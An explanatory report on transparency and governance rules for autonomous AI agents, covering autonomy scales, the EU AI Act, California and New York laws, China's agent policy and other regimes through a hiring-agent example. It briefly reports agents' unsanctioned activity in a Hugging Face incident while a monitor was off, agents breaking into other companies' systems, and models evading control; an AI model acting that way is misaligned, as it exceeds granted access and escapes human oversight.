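# Governance and transparency rules for autonomous AI reasoning

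## What autonomous AI reasoning is and what transparency can mean

In autonomous AI reasoning, an AI system works through a long problem step by step and acts on the results with little human input. Such a system might fix a bug in a program, process an insurance claim or sort a company's job applications. Governments have begun to regulate these systems, and developers and standards bodies have added voluntary frameworks and technical standards. Many of these rules call for transparency, which can mean anything from a one-line notice that a chatbot is a machine to a confidential file of test results for a regulator.

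### How a reasoning model works

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that even the most capable models cannot solve a complex problem in a single step of computation. Instead, they use a kind of scratchpad, writing down the result of the first part of the problem and taking it back in as input for the next.

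A *reasoning model* is a language model that its developer has trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers or acts. Its *chain of thought* is the text in which it writes out those steps. Generating this text takes extra computing power every time someone uses the model, but it lets the model handle harder problems, especially in mathematics, coding and science.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference between models with and without reasoning using a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high before the grinding and stays dry before the drowning. The model without reasoning immediately answers that it is a sugar cube, then defends that answer line by line. The reasoning model starts with the lines, tests a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against them, and settles on the coffee bean. Its written reasoning is readable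 but untidy. At one point it treats the pencil and the candle as good fits for a reason that counts against them.

Researchers use the term *faithfulness* for whether a chain of thought reflects what actually produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes a trend in which some of the newest models can do more without writing out any steps. A later section covers both topics.

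### How an agent turns reasoning into action

A model on its own only produces text. To make a usable product, a developer builds an AI *system* by combining the model with other components, such as a chat window, content filters and web access. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that contains several models. *Scaffolding* is the software that connects a model to tools and lets it plan and pursue goals.

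An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems, though no standard definition exists. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own processes and use of tools (Lassiter and Bent, 2026, *Defining AI Agents*). The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition. That requirement makes rules harder to write, because a system can use tools over dozens of steps and still wait for a person's approval at each one. It is easier to treat such a system as an agent with low autonomy than as something other than an agent.

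A more practical test comes from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators coordinate their work. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) treats a system as an agent if it uses the information it finds in a loop of planning and acting. This requires the ability to reason and plan, access to tools, and some memory of what the system has already done. Searching the web is not enough, since many assistants can do that.

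Suppose a recruiter tells an agent to arrange an interview with an applicant this week. A run might go like this:

1. The scaffolding gives the model the instruction, the applicant's file and a list of the tools it may use: a calendar, an email account and the applicant database.
2. The model writes in its chain of thought that it needs an hour when both interviewers are free. It then produces a request to the calendar tool.
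3. The scaffolding runs the request and adds the result to the model's input. There is one free hour, on Thursday at ten.
4. The model writes that the applicant works mornings, so the time may not suit, but that offering it is better than waiting another week. It produces an email and a request to send it.
5. The email tool sends the message, and the applicant accepts.
6. The model reads the reply and produces two more requests, one to book the hour and one to update the database.

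The model's text leads to an action only when the scaffolding carries out a request. The run leaves several kinds of evidence: the instruction, the reasoning in steps 2 and 4, the requests to the tools, and the tools' replies. The applicant sees a polite email but none of the other evidence, such as the remark that the time would probably be inconvenient.

### Autonomy as a matter of degree

*Autonomy* is how much a system decides and does without a person approving each step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that it is a design decision, separate from the system's capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy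 if it runs all day with nobody watching.

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. It also cites the levels of driving automation as proof that regulators can build on such a scale. The DRCF uses five levels for AI services. The right-hand column of the table applies each level to recruitment.

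| Level | What the system does | In a hiring department |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Reacts to one request, with no initiative, memory or outside action | Summarises a CV when a recruiter asks |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps, uses approved tools and proposes next moves, which the person carries out | Suggests a shortlist and drafts emails for the recruiter to send |
| Operator | Handles a bounded workflow from end to end once a person authorises it, copes with routine exceptions and reports back | Runs the screening for one vacancy, including emails and bookings |
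| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, but needs human approval for high-impact decisions | Spots a staffing gap and opens a search, but asks before making an offer |
| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help | Sets the hiring budget and rewrites its own screening method |

In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant and operator levels and called the top two levels mostly theoretical. This kind of assessment goes out of date quickly because, by one estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the complexity of the software tasks that agents can complete doubles about every seven months.

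The DRCF cites Feng and colleagues for the idea of levels, but the two scales are easy to confuse because Feng and colleagues name their levels after the user, while the DRCF names its levels after the system. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer as the agent takes over. "Operator" therefore refers to a human at the lowest level of their scale and to software in the middle of the DRCF's. The DRCF also includes aspects of sophistication, such as memory and self-improvement, in its criteria, which blurs the distinction Feng and colleagues draw between what a system can do and what its designers let it do alone.

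Even so, a spectrum is more useful than a yes-or-no label. Firms that took part in the DRCF's innovation hub on agents asked regulators not to sort systems into "agentic" and "not agentic". But no scale of this kind measures the stakes, so an agent that files expense claims can sit at the same level as one that turns down job applicants.

### What is disclosed, and to whom

Two questions sort out most of what people mean by transparency. One is what somebody discloses, and for AI systems there are four main possibilities:

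- that an AI is acting at all;
- how the developer built and tested the model, including its training data, known limits and test results;
- what the system did in a given case, meaning the instructions it received, the tools it used and the results;
- how it reasoned, whether in the full chain of thought or in a summary.

People may want very different kinds of transparency. Smith et al. (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, asked participants to rank the kinds of openness an AI tool could offer, including its standing instructions, its training data, a "nutrition label" describing its limits, independent audits and a way to request a review. One option was for people who would "prefer just the answer".

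The other question is who receives the information: the public, a regulator, the company that deploys the system, a person whom a decision affects, or another AI system. Information that suits one recipient may not suit another. Davies and Bearman, for example, want developers to open raw chains of thought to qualified third parties, but they accept that developers have reasons not to release them more widely, because competitors could train models on the text and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Similarly, if an applicant's AI scheduling assistant handles the email in the trace above, a notice deep in the employer's privacy policy will be of little use to it, but a standard label in the message might help.

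*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) defines transparency as a relation between a system and a role, such as candidate, recruiter or auditor. A system is transparent to a role to the degree that the information in it can settle the questions that role has good reason to ask. This definition helps correct the habit of calling a system transparent because its maker has published a long document. It deliberately leaves aside whether the person would understand the answer. It also allows a system to count as transparent to a rejected applicant who has no practical way to find the answer in a thousand pages of logs.

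People who build AI agents also disagree about what transparency means. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 early builders of systems in which several agents work together. Some took transparency to mean telling users what a tool cannot do. Others meant letting developers see a system's inner workings to find bugs, and one wanted audit logs that would let developers and users follow the messages between agents step by step. All 13 worked for the same large technology company, so the study does not show what applicants or regulators want. It does show how a company could satisfy its own engineers' idea of transparency while telling the public almost nothing.

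### Transparency and its neighbours

Five other terms often stand in for transparency, and each means something narrower or different.

*Explainability* is whether someone can give an understandable reason for a particular result. An explanation can be clear and still have little to do with how the result came about. The sugar-cube answer, for example, came with a neat explanation for every line of the riddle. Brännström and colleagues criticize many technical methods for explaining models because their explanations can satisfy the listener without any grounding in the decision process.

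*Interpretability* is whether researchers can understand the computations inside a model. *Monitorability* is how well an observer can tell from a system's reasoning, actions and outputs what it is doing and whether it is misbehaving. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists four places where an overseer can look: the model's internal activations, its chain of thought, its actions in the outside world, and the messages between agents. Interpretability concerns the activations, while monitoring usually relies on the other three. A system that writes down its plans in plain language can be easy to monitor even if nobody can interpret its internals. But a system that is easy to monitor may still go unmonitored. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught its agents' unsanctioned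 activity in the 2026 Hugging Face incident, but the monitor was not running.

*Traceability* means that someone can follow a result back to the steps, data and components that produced it. This gets harder the more agents a system uses. The insurer Allianz uses seven to process a single claim for spoiled food, so an error in the payout could have started with any of them.

*Accountability* means that a person or organisation is obliged to answer for what the system does and to put right what goes wrong. Keeping logs does not create that obligation. The DRCF's position is that a firm's legal responsibility does not change when its system acts autonomously.

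A recruitment tool shows how a system can have one of these properties and lack another. Brännström and colleagues examined the tool for a municipality that was considering adopting it. The tool removes candidates who fail fixed requirements, interviews the rest by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. Software scores most candidates, but the tool sends a minority to human evaluators, and no candidate gets both kinds of score. The documentation explains how the tool chooses between the two routes, but the recruiter can't tell from the results which route a candidate took.

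Anyone with the documentation can therefore learn how the process works in general, but neither the candidate nor the recruiter can tell from a result whether a person or a machine scored it. They lack what the philosopher Kathleen Creel calls *run transparency*, which is knowledge of what a program did on one particular occasion. This gap would be easy to close by adding one field to the output. Other gaps in the same tool may be harder to close. The tool scores free-text answers with a language model, and Brännström and colleagues found no description of what happens between the answer and the score.

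The municipality's existing hiring process, which used no AI, offered little transparency. Recruiters and managers scored applicants on a four-point scale but did not have to document their reasons, and nobody formally recorded the grounds for the shortlist.

### The hiring agent

A simpler, invented case will serve as a test for each duty in the following sections. An employer uses an agent to handle job applications. The agent runs on another company's *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose models available. The employer wrote the agent's instructions and connected the agent to its own applicant database, email and calendar. The model's developer has no contact with the applicants.

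For each vacancy, the agent reads the applications, compares them with the job requirements and emails applicants when something is missing. It books interviews with the strongest candidates. It also emails rejections to some applicants without a person approving each one first. The employer recruits in several countries, so the agent can fall under different laws on the same day.

On the DRCF's scale this is an operator, as it runs a bounded workflow from end to end. Its decisions matter far more than an expense claim does, though, and the people they affect never chose to use it. It raises these questions:

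- Which laws apply to the agent, and which duties fall on the employer and which on the model's developer?
- Do voluntary frameworks or technical standards add anything that the employer could follow or point to?
- Must the emails disclose that an AI wrote them? Must the agent identify itself to an applicant's own AI assistant?
- What must the developer publish about the model, file with a regulator or pass on to the employer?
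- Does anyone have to keep the agent's chain of thought readable, and may an applicant or a regulator see it?
- What instructions and logs must the employer keep, and who must be able to step in and stop the agent?
- What explanation can a rejected applicant demand, and from whom?
- If the agent wrongly rejects every applicant with a foreign degree for a week, whom must the employer or the developer tell, and how soon?
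- Who checks that the developer's statements about the model are true?

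## Which laws apply and what they regulate

The EU, the United States, China, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom and Singapore have no national statute written specifically for AI agents. China has a policy on agents, but it is not a law. Other laws still apply to agents. The EU regulates high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and the general-purpose models that agents are built on. California and New York regulate the companies that train the models. One product can therefore fall under several laws at once, with a different party responsible under each.

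### A use: the EU's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act defines a *high-risk AI system* as one used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III or as a safety component of a regulated product. The Annex III entry on employment includes systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

The high-risk category has no threshold in computation or revenue. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* contrasts an agent that summarises internal documents, which may carry few duties, with one that screens job applicants, which may be high-risk. Using a more powerful model would not change either assessment. A system is exempt from the category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task such as converting CVs to a common format.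 A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, never qualifies for this exemption.

The Act places duties on *providers*, who develop a system and place it on the market or put it into service under their own name, and *deployers*, who use the system in their own work. It also applies to companies outside the EU if they sell the system in the EU or its use affects people there, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The Act does not cover private use, systems built exclusively for military purposes, or research before a product's release, though the limits of the research exemption are disputed.

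A company that breaks the high-risk rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the cap is whichever is lower. A 2026 amendment extended this lower cap to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the medium-sized category. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine is €3 million (3% of turnover) if it qualifies for the lower cap and €15 million if it does not.

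### The delay of 2026

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III), including hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
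| Safety components of regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities. Companies would have had to comply with requirements before anyone had settled how to show compliance, which is a reasonable ground for some delay. But people such as job applicants must wait another 16 months for protections that legislators agreed on in 2024.

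The amendment also clarified a grace period for older systems. A system already in service before the new date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private companies have no such deadline. If an employer put a hiring agent into service in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design, the high-risk rules might never apply to it.

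For agents, a lot depends on what counts as a significant change. Developers replace their models often, and a new model can alter an agent's decisions even if the employer's instructions and tools stay the same. It would be odd to treat replacing the model, which does the agent's reasoning, as a trivial change. But the amendment does not settle whether it is one, so employers have a reason to launch early and describe later changes as minor.

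The rest of the Act continued to take effect. Its bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation, have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Providers and deployers must also help their staff understand AI, a duty that the amendment softened. The rules on telling people when AI is involved have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems already on the market by that date had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as AI-generated.

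### A model: the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

A *general-purpose AI model* can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission used 10^23 operations of training computation as a rough sign that a model belongs in this category. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication.

Heavier duties apply to a *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk*, the Act's category for the most capable general models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point), but the provider may argue that it doesn't belong there. The European Commission may also designate a model that falls below this threshold. A model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in that decision, according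 to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk. This is one of the few places where EU law gives direct weight to the features that make a model useful as an agent.

The model's provider is responsible for compliance, whatever its customers do with the model. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

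### A company: California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if lawmakers amended it. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the final version, signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's law.

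Both laws apply to a *frontier developer*, a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Under the RAISE Act, as the law firm Davis Polk explains, every frontier developer must publish some information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Only large ones must publish and follow a *safety framework*, an account of how the developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models.

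"Severe" has a narrow meaning here. The RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to at least $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- the model, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
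- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Two of the three describe an AI system acting by itself, so autonomy matters in these laws, but only for disasters. An agent could unfairly reject thousands of applicants without coming close to meeting the definition.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's law allows up to $1 million per violation. New York's allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the original New York figures as $10 million and $30 million. New York can also charge a large developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a required disclosure about its ownership and contacts. For comparison, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of €600 million.

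These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company with a model above the threshold has duties under the RAISE Act, but the act's main penalty clause does not apply to it.

### A model on each side of the line

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations used to train a model as C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the words or pieces of words it trains on). For a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, N counts only those in use.

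The EU threshold falls between models A and B below, and the Californian one between C and D.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Presumed systemic risk in the EU? | Frontier model in California? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 billion | 8 trillion | 9.6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| B | 200 billion | 9 trillion | 1.08 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| C | 1 trillion | 16 trillion | 9.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
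| D | 1 trillion | 18 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Model C was trained with nearly ten times the EU's compute threshold but still falls outside the Californian law. A company with revenue of $400 million that trained model D would be a frontier developer but not a large one. With revenue of $600 million, it would be a large frontier developer.

Model C may soon exceed the American thresholds, because they also count later training, including the training that turns a language model into a reasoning model. If the developer uses another 5 × 10^24 operations to teach model C to reason, about 5% of the original amount, the total reaches 1.01 × 10^26 and the model exceeds the threshold.

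All these thresholds exclude the computation a model uses when it works on a customer's problem. This is a weakness particularly for reasoning models, which become more capable by computing for longer at that stage. A developer could keep a model below the threshold in training and let it run for hours on each task. The EU can respond by designating the model, but California's definition does not allow for this.

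### An agent: China's policy of 2026

On 8 May 2026, China's Cyberspace Administration, National Development and Reform Commission, and Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the *Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents*. The official text, which the newsletter Sinocism printed in Chinese alongside a translation, defines agents as systems with autonomous capabilities for "perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". It sets no threshold for computation or revenue, so the definition covers both a modest scheduling agent and a system that runs a factory.

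The policy does not bind companies as a law does. Chinese law allows only statutes, regulations and formal rules to create administrative penalties. The policy is a set of implementation opinions, which are none of these, so it has no maximum fine or compliance date. It treats safety as a "bottom-line requirement" for development, but it relies on industry self-discipline, encourages companies to follow standards and calls for better tools to detect and block agents' misbehaviour. It is as much an industrial policy as a safety policy. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), on the Chinese government's website, calls the document "guidelines" and counts 19 application scenarios that it promotes.

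The policy could still lead to binding rules. It supports mandatory standards for agents in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security, though it does not name recruitment. PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* adds that the State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster progress on AI legislation.

Older Chinese laws that were not written specifically for agents also apply to them. For hiring, the most important is the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, which covers automated decisions about individuals. Its maximum fine is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Rules from 2023 cover generative AI services offered to the public, and labelling rules for AI-generated content have applied since September 2025.

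### South Korea, Japan, Britain and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines several of the approaches above. It regulates uses through a category called *high-impact AI*, whose listed fields include recruitment and loan screening. It regulates models by giving developers safety duties above a threshold of 10^26 operations, which is set in the act's implementing decree. It also places transparency duties on businesses that offer generative AI. The act applies to companies that develop AI or offer products or services built with it, including foreign companies that affect the Korean market.

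South Korea's AI law is one of the broadest in the world, but its penalties are among the weakest. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine that small would hardly affect a large developer, so the ministry's power to order it to stop or correct a violation probably matters more.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect on 1 September 2025, is binding but imposes very few obligations on companies. Its main purpose is to promote AI research and use, and it has no high-risk list, computation threshold or penalties. Companies that use AI in their business must cooperate with government measures. The government may investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, then offer guidance or advice.

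Britain has no general AI statute. Its regulators apply existing law in their own fields, so an employer that uses an agent to handle job applications has to comply with the Equality Act 2010 and with data protection law, where fines reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. This approach avoids having to define an agent, but it has no equivalent of the EU's duties on model developers, and regulators can act only where an existing law applies. Singapore also has no general AI statute and relies on voluntary frameworks and its data protection law.

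### The United States: federal law and the fight over state laws

Congress has not passed a general AI law. Older federal statutes still affect AI, such as the ban on employment discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but no federal statute requires a developer to publish a safety framework or report an incident. California and New York have moved to impose such requirements, and the federal government has tried to stop them.

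On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The order targets laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains law unless Congress overrides it, a court strikes it down or California changes it.

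In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill that would block certain state laws for three years. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

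The word "development" matters because SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate developers, which would make them the obvious targets. A state or city law about how employers choose between applicants regulates a use of AI, and could well survive. The draft might therefore remove the duties of the company that developed the hiring agent's model while leaving the employer's duties in place.

Senate negotiators went further in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. Neither draft has become law, but the Senate version shows that overriding state laws need not mean deregulation, since it would give the federal government a blocking power that neither California nor New York has claimed.

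### The White House accord

The administration has preferred voluntary agreements. In August 2026 it met leading AI companies at the White House and produced a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller developers.

A public agreement followed on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back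 data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to work to stop their AI tools from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems.

The accord is neither a statute nor a regulation, and it sets no fines, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu notes that it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

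Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, The Straits Times reported, but he did not say who might sit on it. State law has more force than the accord. From January 2027, a large developer that ignores its own published safety framework can face a $1 million penalty in New York, whereas ignoring the accord risks embarrassment and perhaps a harsher law later.

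### Do rules about uses already cover agents?

The European Commission thinks that the AI Act needs no separate category for agents. Its Service Desk reasons that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually also has some form of interface, which makes it an AI system under the Act. It concludes that the Act's rules for models and systems apply to agents too, and that an agent that serves a high-risk purpose has to meet the high-risk requirements. It adds that an agent's independence does not take it outside the law, because the Act's definition of an AI system already mentions "varying levels of autonomy". The Commission describes these views as "only preliminary".

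There are good reasons to regulate how AI is used. Rejecting an applicant unfairly does the same harm whether an agent, a simple scoring program or a manager does it. A law based on uses can set requirements according to the potential harm, which scales of autonomy do not measure. It also avoids a legal dispute over what counts as an agent, a term that even the companies building agents define differently. China's definition, for example, is so broad that it barely helps identify which systems are dangerous.

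The objection is that nobody can list a general agent's uses in advance. Under the AI Act, a system's classification depends on the *intended purpose* its provider specifies. That works for a tool sold to screen CVs, but less well for an office agent that has access to email, files and a database and is intended for "administrative tasks". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) lists customer service, recruitment, clinical decision support and the management of critical infrastructure among the jobs that companies already give to agents. Some of these jobs are high-risk and some are not, and one agent could do several of them.

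Under the Act, a company that gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of someone who connects a document summariser to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. The foundation advises teams to review the classification whenever they change an agent's purpose, tools, data or affected users.

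But this answer assumes that a person makes the change. Suppose a manager tells the office agent to fill a vacancy by Friday. The agent finds 300 applications in a shared folder and ranks them to make a shortlist. Nobody chose to use hiring software or checked whether the high-risk rules applied. The manager's employer may still be responsible, but it would learn of its duties only after the ranking, too late to test the system or tell applicants about it.

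The Commission is right that the Act covers agents, and the rules on general-purpose models provide some protection when a use is unforeseen. However, those rules focus on severe, large-scale risks and would do little for the 300 applicants. Data protection and discrimination law would protect them more, since neither depends on what the provider intended. The objection therefore identifies a real gap, but only in the duties that must be met before a general agent drifts into sensitive work. Classifying agents by their access as well as their purpose could narrow that gap further. An agent able to open the applicant database would then count as a hiring system until someone blocked that access.

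### How each regime classifies the hiring agent

The employer's hiring agent is an easier case, because the employer built it for one listed purpose. In the EU it will be a high-risk system. It filters and evaluates applicants, which involves profiling, so the exception for minor tasks does not apply.

The employer is probably both provider and deployer, even though it did not make the model. It combined the model with instructions and tools to make a new system, then put that system into service for its own use. The model's developer is responsible for the model under the separate rules on general-purpose AI. If the employer had bought a finished hiring agent from another company, that company would be the provider and the employer would have the lighter duties of a deployer.

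Which authority supervises a company depends on the same facts. Under the amended Act, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive authority over most systems whose provider also made the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the company that did. Here the two companies are unrelated, so a national authority supervises the employer and the AI Office supervises the developer, and an inquiry into a single unfair rejection could involve both authorities.

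Elsewhere the agent gets a different label in almost every place where the employer recruits.

| Place | What the agent counts as | Who has duties | Maximum penalty for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | High-risk system from 2 December 2027 | Employer as provider and deployer; developer for the model | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California | Nothing under SB 53; an automated decision tool under state privacy rules from 1 January 2027 | Developer, if above the thresholds; employer, if the privacy law covers it | None under SB 53; privacy fines apply per violation |
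| New York | Nothing under the RAISE Act; probably an automated employment decision tool under a New York City law enforced since July 2023 | Developer, if above the thresholds; employer for jobs in the city | None under the RAISE Act; up to $1,500 per violation of the city law |
| China | An agent under the 2026 policy, which does not bind | Employer, under personal information law | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |
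| South Korea | Probably high-impact AI | Developer; the employer's role is uncertain | 30 million won, if the act binds it |
| Japan | No special category | Employer must cooperate with government measures | None under the AI Promotion Act |
| United Kingdom | No special category | Employer, under equality and data protection law | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover for data protection breaches |
| Singapore | No special category | Employer, under data protection law | S$1 million or 10% of local turnover, whichever is higher |

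The Korean entry is uncertain because the act applies to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services built with it. An employer that uses an agent only for its own recruitment may count as a user, but this employer assembled the agent itself, which looks more like development. The degree of human involvement also affects whether a system counts as high-impact, and the hiring agent sends some rejections that no person has approved.

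In California and New York, the employer cannot become a frontier developer just by writing instructions, because instructions do not add to the model's training computation. The employer's duties in those states come from employment, privacy and discrimination law. The developer's duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act depend on the model's size and the developer's revenue, and are the same however the employer uses the model.

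## Voluntary frameworks and technical standards for AI agents

Most of the detailed guidance on running AI agents is voluntary. Singapore, the United States and a group of allied cybersecurity agencies all published such guidance in 2026, and standards bodies are working on more. Ignoring it is not in itself illegal, but a company that does so may find it harder to win contracts, buy insurance or defend itself in court.

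### How a voluntary text gains force

Voluntary standards gain legal effect most directly through a legal presumption of compliance. A *harmonised standard* is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the law it covers. Companies can comply in other ways, but then they must show that their approach meets the law's requirements. Until such standards exist for general-purpose models, developers can rely on the EU's code of practice to show that they comply.

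Texas gives voluntary frameworks a similar role. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, provides a defence for a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised risk management framework. The act names one by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

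Buyers can also make voluntary recommendations binding. If an employer copies one into its contract with a supplier, the supplier has to follow it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects NIST's work on agents to influence procurement requirements and the actions of supervisors.

Insurers could have a similar effect. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) cites a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left significant gaps in cover. The percentage is so large partly because few companies used generative AI in 2021. An insurer that offers to fill those gaps will want evidence that its customers control their agents, and it could conveniently use a recognised framework as a checklist.

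A court may use a published framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Following common practice helps but is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A company that ignores a precaution its own government has published for free would have a weaker defence than the tug owner had.

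### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) notes that compliance is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework covers companies that buy agents as well as those that build them.

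The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has four parts, called dimensions. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June.

The first dimension is to *assess and bound the risks upfront*. IMDA lists factors that make an agent's mistakes more harmful or more likely, and the hiring agent is at the risky end of most of them.

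| Factor | Example of lower risk | The hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Field of use | Summarises internal meetings | Helps decide who gets a job |
| Sensitive data | Sees only public information | Reads applicants' personal details |
| Scope of actions | Can read a database but not change it | Updates records, books interviews and sends emails |
| Reversibility | Schedules a meeting it can move | Sends rejections it cannot take back |
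| Autonomy | Follows a fixed procedure | Rejects some applicants without approval |
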